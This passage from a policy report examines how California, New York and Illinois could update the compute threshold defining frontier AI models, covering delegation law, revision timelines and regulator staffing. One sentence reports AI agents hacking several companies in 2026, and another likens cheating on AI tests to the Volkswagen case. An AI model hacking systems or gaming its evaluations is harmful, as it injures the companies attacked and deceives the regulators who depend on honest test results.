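One awkward criterion in the bill required the agency, when setting the figures, to consider the computing power used to train "covered models" that someone had identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. Covered models were, by definition, above the existing threshold. If the agency wanted to lower the threshold because a smaller model had turned out to be dangerous, that model would not count under this criterion, and a company suing the agency would have pointed this out. The agency could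 have relied on the bill's stated purpose, input from academics and others, and any lower federal threshold. It would probably have won, but the drafters could have avoided this dispute by writing "models" instead of "covered models".

### Standards that change after a state adopts them

Some people would rather have states follow a national or international definition than maintain their own. A state can adopt an outside standard as it stands on a given day without any constitutional difficulty. Adopting future versions as well raises constitutional problems, because someone outside the state can then change its law.

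New York's highest court struck down an arrangement of this kind in *Darweger v. Staats* (1935). The state had made industry codes approved under a federal recovery law enforceable as state law, and the court held that the legislature had unlawfully delegated its power. California's courts tend to avoid the problem by interpretation. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the state supreme court held that a statute referring to a particular outside law normally adopts that law as it stood when the statute was enacted. If California amended SB 53 to define "frontier model" by citing a section of federal law, a court would probably apply the version in force when the amendment was enacted. To match later changes by Congress or a federal agency, the state would have to amend its statute each time.

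Private standards raise a further concern because the parties the law regulates may write them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal companies only proposed prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. Kagan relied on both rulings in the FCC case, where a private company calculates the program's costs but the agency makes the final decision.

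State courts can be stricter. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law required doctors to rate injuries under the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. The state's supreme court struck down that provision in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), and the next year the legislature passed a new law that named a specific edition.

A state that defined a frontier model as whatever the Frontier Model Forum says it is would face all of these problems, because the Forum is a group of AI developers. Letting an agency consider the Forum's definition and then adopt its own would be much safer. A regulatory board with a majority of industry members has a separate problem under federal antitrust law, which the Supreme Court applied to North Carolina's dental board in 2015.

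The New York and Illinois laws already use outside standards that can change, though only for how companies comply. Once New York designates a federal incident-reporting rule, a developer can follow that rule instead of the state's, and breaking the federal rule then violates the state Act. Illinois goes further by treating compliance with a designated federal standard as compliance with the whole Act, so the standard must also require independent audits. If the federal rule later changes, the state duty changes with it. As safeguards, New York's office must revoke the designation when the federal rule stops being equivalent, and the Illinois General Assembly requires the agency to update the guidance on its website. A definition that followed a federal one could have the same safeguards.

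Insurance regulators use a slower method that raises fewer doubts. Their national association writes a model regulation, and each state adopts its own version. Singas noted that a best-interest requirement derived from one of these models applies in dozens of states. Frontier AI regulators could do the same with a shared definition, but legislators would first have to give them the power to adopt it.

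### How far courts defer to an agency's reading

For forty years federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The ruling interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it doesn't bind state courts, but it encouraged an existing movement among states to end such deference. In 2018 Florida's voters barred state judges from deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. Indiana passed a law against deference in 2024, and Kentucky and Texas did so in 2025.

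Under *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), California courts review two kinds of agency rule differently. If the legislature has given an agency power to make law, judges ask only whether a rule lies within that power and is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. If the agency is interpreting a statute, they weigh its view according to the agency's care, consistency and expertise. Judges decide for themselves whether the agency had the power to make the rule. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025), the state's supreme court applied this approach to the utilities commission, replacing a more deferential standard.

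New York judges defer to an agency on questions that depend on its knowledge of how an industry operates, but decide for themselves questions that depend only on the words of the statute. Illinois courts give weight to an agency's reading of an unclear law that it administers, but are not bound by it.

Courts would not defer to DIGIT on whether it may change the 10^26 threshold, because that depends on the words of the Act. They would give its view some weight on technical questions, such as whether generating practice answers is part of training or whether 8-bit operations should count the same as 16-bit ones. How much weight would depend on whether DIGIT had staff who understood the question, so the state has a legal as well as a practical reason to hire them.

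Once an agency has the power, courts review its choices lightly. In the insurance case, challengers had to show that the rule was "so lacking in reason" that it was essentially arbitrary. New York also requires an agency to estimate a rule's costs, explain why it exceeds any federal minimum, and consider its effect on small businesses. The insurance department gave no dollar figure for the cost and dismissed an industry estimate of $5 million to $10 million as "overinflated", and the court accepted that.

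A number chosen by DIGIT under an explicit grant would therefore be hard to overturn. A definition based on what models can do would be easier to challenge, because companies could say it was too vague to follow, but that challenge would still be unlikely to succeed. New York's judges apply a looser vagueness standard to economic regulation, and they upheld the phrase "best interest" in the insurance rule partly because the department had spelled out the steps an agent must take. DIGIT could make a similar defense of a capability rule that specified the tests and the passing scores.

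### Drafting a grant that would survive

A clause written for New York, with the lessons of these cases in mind, might read:

> The office shall set by regulation, and review each year, the number of operations above which a foundation model is a frontier model. The number must be one at which models can materially contribute to a catastrophic risk, and must be no lower than 10^24 and no higher than 10^27. The office shall publish the evidence for its choice, including evidence about models below the current number.

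The stated purpose is the main legal limit on how the office may change the threshold. The office can use it to determine which way to move the threshold when training becomes more efficient, and may not raise the threshold merely because the largest runs have grown. Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the leading developers' runs, but an agency told to pursue both goals would have to make the policy choice that *Boreali* reserves for legislators.

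A range keeps the office from covering every hobbyist or exempting the whole industry, and it meets the Illinois requirement to identify who might be regulated. The statute still needs a purpose, because a numerical limit can leave an agency with almost boundless power if the limit is generous enough, as Kagan observed in the FCC case. If the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, it would reach a floor of 10^24 in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate and about four at the threefold rate. The office would then have to ask the legislature for a new range.

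Some updates need no delegation. SB 1047 provided for annual inflation adjustments to its dollar figures using an official price index, which required no one's judgment. A legislature could similarly lower a compute threshold by a fixed percentage each year. The percentage would be a guess, because no official index of training efficiency exists, but the legislature could let the agency correct it within limits.

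A legislature's power to review agency rules has legal limits. The US Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an agency's rule by a vote of one chamber, and courts in Alaska and New Jersey have rejected similar vetoes by their own legislatures. A waiting period would avoid this problem, because the rule would take effect a fixed time after the office sent it to the legislature, which could pass an ordinary bill to stop it. Illinois already has a joint committee of legislators that reviews proposed rules and can block some of them.

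The clause also needs a fallback. SB 1047 kept the original figures in force if the agency missed its first deadline, but it did not provide for a court striking down a later rule. A sentence restoring the last valid figures would prevent a gap in which no company was covered.

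## How long a revision takes

A legislature could draft a clause letting an agency change the compute threshold and expect it to survive in court. The clause's value depends largely on whether the agency would act faster than the legislature. On paper, it would, since New York's ordinary rulemaking can take about three months, while California's ordinary legislative process takes 19 months. But California's privacy agency took four years to finish one set of rules.

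### California's first cycle

The California Department of Technology stopped taking public input on the three definitions on 1 June 2026, and its report is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators agree with the report, they can introduce a bill early in the new session. Both houses must pass the bill by mid-September, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto it. Ordinary California statutes take effect the following January, so a new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. On the same calendar, Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

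That is 19 months after the public input closed. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in June 2026 will take about 6 × 10^24 by then, a 17-fold drop. At the threefold rate, the drop is a little under sixfold. The new figure would then stay in force for at least a year, so the public input behind it would be 31 months old before another bill could replace it. By then the drop would be about 100-fold at the faster rate and 17-fold at the slower one.

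The department can shorten the lag a little, because the statute tells it to assess recent evidence and it may look beyond the submissions. It has good reason to do so, because nobody who wrote to it before June could have cited METR's 5 November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic or Kaplan's 4 December disclosure about the size of Anthropic's training runs. Kaplan's disclosure came four weeks before the report was due, which left little time to rethink a recommendation.

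Delay also affects a threshold meant to pick out the leading developers, because more companies could cross it as training runs grow. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, describes the yearly review mainly as a guard against this and warns that there is "no guarantee" the figures will keep up. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A 19-month delay in raising the threshold mostly means extra transparency reports, a much smaller harm than missing a dangerous model.

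The department has not yet indicated what it favors. California's public register of the reports its agencies owe lists this one under *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a due date every January through 2039. In August 2026 the register showed no filing. The department's page for the review doesn't include the submissions either, so in early December outsiders could not tell whether anyone had asked for a lower figure, a higher one or a different measure.

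The first recommendation may matter more than the later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that California's early choices, including which companies it covers, will shape for years how the state manages AI risk.

### Faster routes through Sacramento

California can move faster than its ordinary calendar. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists four ways: an urgency clause, a bill tied to the budget, an executive order, or emergency powers. An urgency clause makes a bill take effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of each house. That much support is possible. The Senate accepted the final SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, and two-thirds of its 40 members is 27. An executive order would not work here because a governor can't change a statutory definition.

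A governor can hurry the advice, though. On 18 September 2026, after AI agents had hacked several companies, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked about four subjects:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
- independent checks of the documents that developers file
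- a "kill switch" for frontier models
- a wider definition of the safety incidents that developers must report.

The agency worked with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, and the state published the result on 18 November, two months after the order. The Department of Technology's deadline is seven months after the close of public input.

Newsom asked for a new definition of a reportable incident because the state had just learned that its existing one missed a real hack. He did not ask about the compute threshold, and the summary of the recommendations from the Governor of California leaves it out. No comparable event has yet embarrassed anyone over the threshold, and because it goes out of date slowly, there is no particular moment when a governor would need to act.

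The November recommendations could still speed up a new threshold. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor promoted them as a blueprint for state legislation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on them from January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think a bill could pass early in the year, and that the states offer the best chance of fast action on AI. The department's report is due just as legislators start drafting, so they could put a new definition into the same bill. In later years, there may be no such bill when the report arrives.

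Even hurried agencies take a while to write detailed standards. In the same order, Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to speed up its work on two AI auditing laws he had signed that month. The new deadlines, 1 May and 1 December 2027, were about 7 and 14 months away.

Under the rulemaking power that legislators dropped from SB 53, the attorney general could have made a first revision as early as the start of 2027, a year before the earliest ordinary bill could apply.

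### New York and Illinois

New York's DIGIT sends its first report to the governor and legislative leaders by 1 January 2028. The New York legislature does most of its work between January and June, so a bill based on that report could pass by the summer of 2028, but it might not take effect until much later. Legislators passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after the first vote.

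The Illinois agency reports by 1 January 2029. Illinois bills that pass by the end of May normally take effect the next January unless they name another date, so a new Illinois definition would probably apply from 2030. Legislators often also give companies extra time to comply. For example, the governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, but its requirements for safety frameworks and outside audits start only in January 2028, as Crowell & Moring explain.

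DIGIT's other route is a rule, which could settle which operations count or, if a future legislature allowed it, change the 10^26 figure. An ordinary New York rulemaking has four main steps:

1. The agency drafts the rule and estimates its costs and its effects on small businesses, rural areas and jobs.
2. It publishes a notice in the *State Register*, the official weekly bulletin, and gives the public at least 60 days to comment.
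3. If it then changes the text substantially, it publishes the revision and takes comments for at least another 45 days.
4. It publishes its response to the comments with a notice of adoption, and the rule can take effect that day.

An ordinary rule takes about three months to adopt if the draft is finished and the agency doesn't revise it. An agency that finds an immediate threat to public health, safety or general welfare can adopt an emergency rule at once, but the rule lapses after 90 days unless the agency renews it. DIGIT would struggle to justify an emergency rule for a threshold that has been going out of date for years, but could justify one after a serious incident involving a model below the threshold.

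### What state rulemaking has taken in practice

The California Privacy Protection Agency is probably the closest precedent for a new, small state body with a technical subject. Voters created it in November 2020, with a five-member board, and gave it until 1 July 2022 to adopt rules on many subjects, including automated decision-making, such as software that decides who gets a loan or a job interview. The agency first asked the public for ideas in September 2021. It missed the deadline, and its first rules, finished in March 2023, did not cover automated decisions. A business group sued, and a trial judge delayed enforcement of those rules by up to a year, but an appeals court reversed the order in February 2024.

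The board published draft rules on automated decisions in late 2023 and formally proposed a text about a year later, in November 2024. It took comments, revised the text in May 2025, took comments again, and adopted the rules that July. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks every California regulation, approved them in September 2025, more than three years after the deadline. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

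The formal stage took only ten months of those four years. California law sets a one-year limit on that stage, and the agency met it. The delay came earlier, while the agency hired its first staff and the board argued over what the rules should cover. DIGIT will start in much the same position, though it is part of a large department.

The definition became narrower during revision. The proposed text covered technology that executes a human's decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it. In a comment published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, one commenter objected to the first category, giving the example of a law firm that decides to pay a bonus to every associate who works more than a certain number of hours and uses a program to work out who qualifies. The commenter argued that the program makes no decision, so the agency had no authority over it.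 The revised definition covered only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed it as a more workable threshold.

Some of this was ordinary improvement, since the bonus example is a good one. But dropping "substantially facilitates" also removed many tools from the rule that shape decisions a person formally makes. Each round of comment gives companies another chance to narrow a rule, and the larger ones and their associations can afford to comment in every round. The California Association of Realtors, for example, sent letters in February and May 2025 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Reviewing a definition every year would reopen that argument each time.

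The same agency has kept a different number up to date. The privacy law uses yearly revenue as one test of whether it covers a business, and the agency must adjust that threshold for inflation every second January. On 1 January 2025 it rose from $25 million to $26.625 million, on schedule and without dispute. The agency only had to apply an official price index. Compute thresholds have no such index, but the contrast suggests that the agency's size was not the only cause of the delay.

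New York's Department of Financial Services, which includes DIGIT, has a better record. Its cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies took effect in March 2017. The department released a draft of a major amendment in July 2022, formally proposed it that November, revised it in June 2023 and adopted it on 1 November 2023, about 15 months after the first draft. The last of the new requirements took effect two years later.

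The amendment changed the thresholds that determine each company's duties, which is very close to what a revised AI definition would do. The department raised the limits below which a small company is exempt from most of the rule, from 10 employees to 20 and from $5 million in yearly revenue to $7.5 million. It also created a group of "Class A" companies with extra duties. These have at least $20 million in yearly revenue from New York business, and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue overall.

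So the department DIGIT belongs to can redefine a regulated group in a little over a year. By then it had run the rule for more than five years and had a division of cybersecurity staff. It left the rule's size thresholds unchanged from 2017 to 2023, which did little harm because head count and revenue measure a company's size about as well after six years as before. At the threefold annual rate, a compute threshold left unchanged for six years would drift more than 700-fold.

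Both rulemakings also involved much more than changing one figure. The privacy agency was writing rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments at the same time, and the New York amendment rewrote most of the cybersecurity rule. Changing a single number should take less time, and the best evidence for that comes from the federal government.

### Changing one number: computer exports

During the 1990s the United States required a license to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Presidents kept raising the limit as computers got faster.

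| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in those countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit did not change for almost four years, then rose five times in 30 months. Presidents could make these changes because Congress had left the number to the executive branch and because federal law exempts foreign-affairs rules from the usual public comment requirement. President Clinton also promised in 1999 to review the limits every six months.

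In 1997 Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The president could raise the threshold, but had to report to Congress and then wait 180 days. Clinton announced a rise to 6,500 in July 1999, and it took effect early in 2000. In between, Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old threshold. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. If a legislature requires a long wait before an agency can change a compute threshold, the threshold could similarly become outdated before the change takes effect.

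The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that MTOPS was out of date, partly because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a powerful one. Officials changed the MTOPS figure three times in 2000 and January 2001 alone, but the Commerce Department took more than five years, until 2006, to replace MTOPS with another measure. AI regulators may also find that a measure takes longer to replace than a figure does to update, since no new figure can solve the problems that distillation and heavy use of computation after training create for their measure.

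All five changes also loosened the rule, which exporters wanted. Lowering an AI threshold would instead bring in companies that would prefer to stay out. The federal government can also tighten a rule quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly based on how fast the chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia made versions with slower connections and kept selling. A year later the department dropped that criterion and brought the new chips under the rule. The department had specialist staff, national security powers and no duty to take comments first. A state office has none of these, except that it can skip prior comments by issuing a short-lived emergency rule.

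### Leaving the number to one official

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the default threshold of 10^25 operations through a "delegated act", a binding change that needs no new legislation. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The whole process might take six to nine months. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, without changing the threshold.

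According to Crowell & Moring, the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. The Commission may have felt less pressure to change it because the threshold only creates a presumption, and because a figure that is a tenth of the American one takes longer to become too high.

American presidents have tried a similar arrangement twice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 operations, the figure that the three states later adopted. He told the commerce secretary to set the technical conditions and update them regularly, but the secretary had not changed the figure when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal program for frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order contains no compute figure and lets the director of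 the National Security Agency decide which models are covered.

The director could in principle change the definition in a day, partly because the program is voluntary and a bad definition doesn't force anyone to do anything. A state that attached penalties and fees to a definition set this way would run into constitutional limits on delegation, and a company could fairly complain that it had no way to know the rules in advance. An intelligence agency may also rely on evidence it can't publish, which would make its choice of definition hard for outsiders to check.

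### Allowing for the delay

The table compares these timetables and shows how far a compute threshold would drift during each. Drift is the factor by which the number of operations needed for a given ability would fall.

| Route | Time | Drift at threefold yearly gain | Drift at sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York rule, legal minimum | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| EU delegated act, estimated | 9 months | 2.3 | 3.8 |
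| California privacy rules, formal stage only | 10 months | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| New York cybersecurity amendment, draft to adoption | 15 months | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| California bill, from the close of public input | 19 months | 5.7 | 17 |
| California privacy rules, from the first call for ideas | 48 months | 81 | 1,300 |

An experienced agency can revise a definition a few months faster than a legislature can by ordinary bill, but a new agency may be much slower. Yearly revision by rule, as in SB 1047, would leave little time to spare. If the formal stage took ten months every time, as it did for the privacy agency, officials would begin each revision almost as soon as they finished the last.

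Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI think any threshold will become obsolete, so its designers should make quick, regular and easy updating a core aim. Legislators could also get around some of the delay by setting the number for the period when it will apply. Suppose California's legislators want the threshold in mid-2028 to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in June 2026, 25 months earlier. If they assume that efficiency improves a little over fourfold a year, between the two published rates, they would choose about 5 × 10^24. If the true rate were threefold or sixfold, that figure would be wrong by a factor of about two in mid-2028. The old figure of 10^26 would be wrong by a factor of 10 at the threefold rate and about 42 at the sixfold rate.

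The department could include this calculation in its first report, since it needs only public estimates and some arithmetic. Legislators might find it hard to defend a number that looks too low on the day they vote for it. The guess would also be wrong if AI systems speed up research as much as METR's estimate suggests they might.

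## Staff and technical expertise in small state regulators

Adjusting a threshold for expected efficiency gains takes little arithmetic, but someone on the state's staff has to know which estimates to trust and notice when a disclosure like Kaplan's overturns them. New York has planned an office that could employ such people, but had barely begun to staff it by autumn 2026. California's budget proposal for SB 53 funded staff to receive reports and enforce the law, but none in the department that reviews the definitions.

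### New York's plan and its first hires

Governor Hochul's January 2026 budget proposal included $21.2 million to set up DIGIT and hire 32 people, according to the New York Assembly Ways and Means Committee's *Yellow Book* (2026). The same staff would oversee both frontier developers and data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information. Hochul's original plan also had DIGIT coordinating state policy on online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). If a third of the staff worked on frontier AI, that would be ten or eleven people.

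According to Spangler, DIGIT's only full-time employee in September was Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act and a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and used to head compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits DIGIT's first tasks, registering developers and telling them what the Act requires, but gives less reason to think he could tell whether a developer's compute figure is plausible.

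WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that employees of the Department of Financial Services with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, along with the state's information technology and homeland security agencies. More full-time staff were due in the following weeks and months. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November.

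A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a second body, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will take developers to court when they break the Act. The unit was still hiring, EconoTimes reported. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, is also a lawyer, from the office's Economic Justice Division. ASSET will also enforce laws on chatbots and AI-generated intimate images and supply technical expertise to investigators across the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Putting lawyers in charge makes sense for a law that mostly requires disclosure, but the definitions need at least one person who has worked on large training runs, and neither appointee has.

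The best evidence that New York could build such a team comes from DIGIT's parent department. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, told legislators that she had tripled the number of people regulating virtual currency companies in her four years running that work. In that time the department issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, was defending its budget and did not say how small the team had been. But the department did manage to hire for virtual currency, which was also a new technology whose specialists could earn more in the industry.

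### Two posts in Sacramento

California planned on a smaller scale. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to receive incident reports and risk summaries under SB 53. The Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists both requests and explains that the Legislature's original estimates left out the emergency office's costs because of late amendments to the bill. Neither request funds the Department of Technology's yearly review, so the department would have to staff it from its existing budget or get separate funding.

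The agenda also describes problems with the emergency office's technical work. The office expected to finish a new digital 911 system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has spent $456.6 million since 2019, and the office now expects to finish in 2030. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and most of the money went to monthly operating costs. Buying a telephone network also requires different skills than reading a report about a rogue AI model. Committee staff complained that earlier updates had left out or understated serious problems. That complaint is more relevant here, because SB 53 relies on the same office to summarize incidents for the Legislature.

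The Illinois agency may have an advantage over the other two states' bodies. In 2003 the state merged its Department of Nuclear Safety into the emergency management agency, which still employs specialists in reactors and radiation. Illinois has 11 operating reactors, more than any other state, and their owners pay fees that support the work. Although nuclear engineers don't know how to train a language model, the agency has spent two decades hiring technical staff at state pay, funding them with industry fees, and dealing with companies that know their plants better than any inspector does.

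| Body | Staff planned for AI work | Money | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, New York | 32, shared with data brokers and other subjects | $21.2 million proposed | Registration, reports, rules, recommendations |
| Office of Emergency Services, California | 2 | $618,000 a year proposed | Receive incident reports and risk summaries |
| Department of Justice, California | 8 | $2.2 million proposed, then $2.1 million a year | Enforcement |
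| Department of Technology, California | None in the SB 53 requests above | None in those requests | Review the definitions |

Short staffing is common in state AI work generally. In a November 2026 survey by the association of state chief information officers, cited by StateScoop, 75 percent of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials oversee their own governments' use of AI, which is easier to hire for than frontier training.

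### What state pay can buy

The PEF's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), an analysis by the union that represents New York's professional state employees, reports $227.2 million for salaries and a workforce of 1,441 at the Department of Financial Services. That averages about $158,000 each, which is good pay for a state job, where even the governor earns $250,000, but low for an AI laboratory. In federal visa filings from 2025, base salaries for technical staff ranged from roughly $300,000 to $690,000 at Anthropic and from about $200,000 to $530,000 at OpenAI. The filings leave out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

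DIGIT's budget of $21.2 million, or $662,500 for each of its 32 posts, could cover much more than ordinary pay. At the department's average salary, the staff would cost about $5 million, or $8 million if benefits add 60 percent. The remaining $13 million would have to cover computer systems and contracts, but some of it could go to a few much higher salaries. Two engineers at $500,000 each would add $1 million a year. If eight developers shared that cost equally, each would pay $125,000.

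The obstacle is mostly the pay scale, and states have made exceptions to it before. California lets its public pension funds pay investment managers far more than the governor earns, because the funds would otherwise lose them to private firms. A legislature could do the same for a handful of AI posts, though it would have to defend paying those staff several times what their supervisors earn. Some researchers would also accept a large pay cut to work on safety, and a state needs only a few. Staff who come from the industry may still have ties to it, which raises concerns about industry influence more than about skill.

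Keeping people matters as much as hiring them. New York's budget documents projected that 7 to 14 percent of the department's staff would leave in a year. At 10 percent, a team of two has a 19 percent chance of losing at least one person within a year and 47 percent within three. California's two-person unit could easily lose half its knowledge before the Legislature acts on its first few reports. A larger department absorbs such losses more easily, which is a reason to put these offices inside one.

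### Utility commissions and medical boards

State utility commissions, which set electricity, gas and water rates, are the closest older example of a state body that has to check technical claims by a few large companies. In New York, the Department of Public Service does the commission's technical work. The PEF's *DPS FY26 Narrative* (2025) shows a planned workforce of 628 at the department and an average salary budget of about $119,000. In several small states, a commission has only a few dozen employees to do similar work.

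Even New York's commission has fewer staff than planned. It had 556 people in March 2025, and the state expected 70 to leave and planned to hire 120 over the next year, which would have brought the total to 606. For the following year, the governor proposed no growth, with 55 departures and 55 hires, according to the Assembly committee's figures.

Utility commissioners are rarely engineers. Many are lawyers, and a typical commissioner has been in office only a few years, according to Michigan State University's Institute of Public Utilities. The permanent staff have the technical knowledge. They mostly test a utility's own figures in formal hearings, where the utility must produce its records and other parties can question its witnesses. None of the three frontier AI laws gives a state body a similar procedure for checking compute figures.

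*Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (2012), by Adam Fremeth and Guy Holburn, examined electricity rate reviews between 1980 and 2000. It found that state commissions that knew more about a utility were more likely to open a review of its rates. Fremeth and Holburn attribute this to the burden of proof a regulator must meet before it can change anything, which is harder to meet when the company holds the evidence. If the same is true of AI, an understaffed office is more likely to leave an old threshold in place than to choose a bad new one. New York and Illinois make it easy to leave thresholds alone, since their laws call for recommended updates "if any".

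Utility commissions have recently had to assess demand from data centers, which, like the size of a training run, is hard for a regulator to judge from outside. Developers ask several utilities for power for the same project, so the requests add up to far more than anyone will use, and a commission can't tell which projects are real. In July 2025, Ohio's commission required new data centers above 25 megawatts served by AEP Ohio, a large utility, to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they said they needed, even if they used less. The utility's queue of requests then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. The rule made inflated forecasts expensive, so the commission didn't need to forecast demand better than the companies did.

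A state could apply the idea to AI by requiring developers to report each model's training compute and penalizing them if an auditor or whistleblower later showed the figure to be wrong. DIGIT could then rely on the figures with fewer experts of its own. The penalty would deter false reports only if someone occasionally checked them, and only about facts the developer knows. DIGIT would still have to work out where to set the threshold.

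Medical boards license and discipline doctors. Doctors usually hold most of the seats, so the boards do not lack expertise, but they still fall badly behind on cases. California law sets the state's medical board a goal of finishing an investigation within 180 days of a complaint, or a year if the case is complex. The board receives around 10,000 complaints a year, and cases that end in formal discipline have recently taken about three years on average. Each of these cases needs an investigator, medical records, an expert reviewer and then lawyers. The delay comes from the number of cases and a shortage of investigators.

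Frontier AI regulators oversee few companies and should have few cases, so they can probably avoid a backlog of that kind. But the boards' experience suggests that enforcement can be expensive even for regulators who know their subject well. The boards also seldom write the standard they enforce. Whether a doctor was negligent depends on what other doctors would have done, so the standard changes as medicine does. AI developers do not yet have an accepted practice that a legal definition could follow in this way.

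### How California's air regulator became expert

The California Air Resources Board may have more technical expertise on its staff than any other state regulator. It employs well over a thousand people, runs its own vehicle-testing laboratories, and has revised its emission limits many times since the state created it in 1967. Its first chairman, Arie Haagen-Smit, was the Caltech chemist who had shown that sunlight turns car exhaust into smog.

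The board's staff has also changed its position when its numbers proved wrong. In 1990 the board required that 2 percent of the cars large carmakers offered in California in 1998 produce no emissions. In 1996, after reviewing progress in batteries, it dropped the early targets and kept a later one. An AI regulator would have to make similar judgments about how fast a technology is developing, although training methods change much faster than batteries did.

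Several things made this possible, and most of them would be hard for a state to copy quickly. Los Angeles had been studying and regulating smog for twenty years before the board existed. Congress then gave California, alone among the states, permission to seek approval for its own vehicle standards, so the board's engineers had real decisions to make. Congress voted in 2025 to cancel some of those approvals, and California sued. Fees on vehicles and polluters provided steady funding. Most important, carmakers had to get each new model certified before selling it in California, and the board could test the cars itself.

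The Volkswagen case, which Brundage uses as a warning about cheating on AI tests, shows how a state regulator can combine outside research with its own testing and its power to refuse certification. Researchers at West Virginia University first noticed in 2014 that the company's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Engineers at the California Air Resources Board then spent more than a year testing the cars and rejecting the company's explanations. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after federal and state officials had refused to certify its 2016 diesels.

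The three AI laws require no such approval. A developer releases a model and publishes a report, and the state has no right to inspect the training records or test the model beforehand. Hiring engineers to enforce these laws would do less good than hiring them at the air board, because they would have less to examine. Newsom's November recommendations, which call for independent testing throughout training, would change that in California if legislators adopt them.

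### Enforcement without specialists

New York City has tried using a general-purpose agency to regulate an AI product. Its Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants if employers use the output to replace or substantially assist their own judgment, according to the National Law Review. Employers must have an outside auditor check the software for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly handles matters such as business licenses, deceptive sales and sick leave, enforces the law.

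A New York State Comptroller's audit published in December 2025 found that the city department waited for complaints and received only two during the audit period. When the auditors called the city's 311 line to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had little technical expertise and had not used the city's technology office, which could have helped.

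The city could have fixed much of this without AI engineers, through a routine check, a working complaint line and a call to another city office. A small staff could do all three. The state's auditors were not AI engineers either, and they found 17 times as many possible violations as the city had by looking harder at the same companies.

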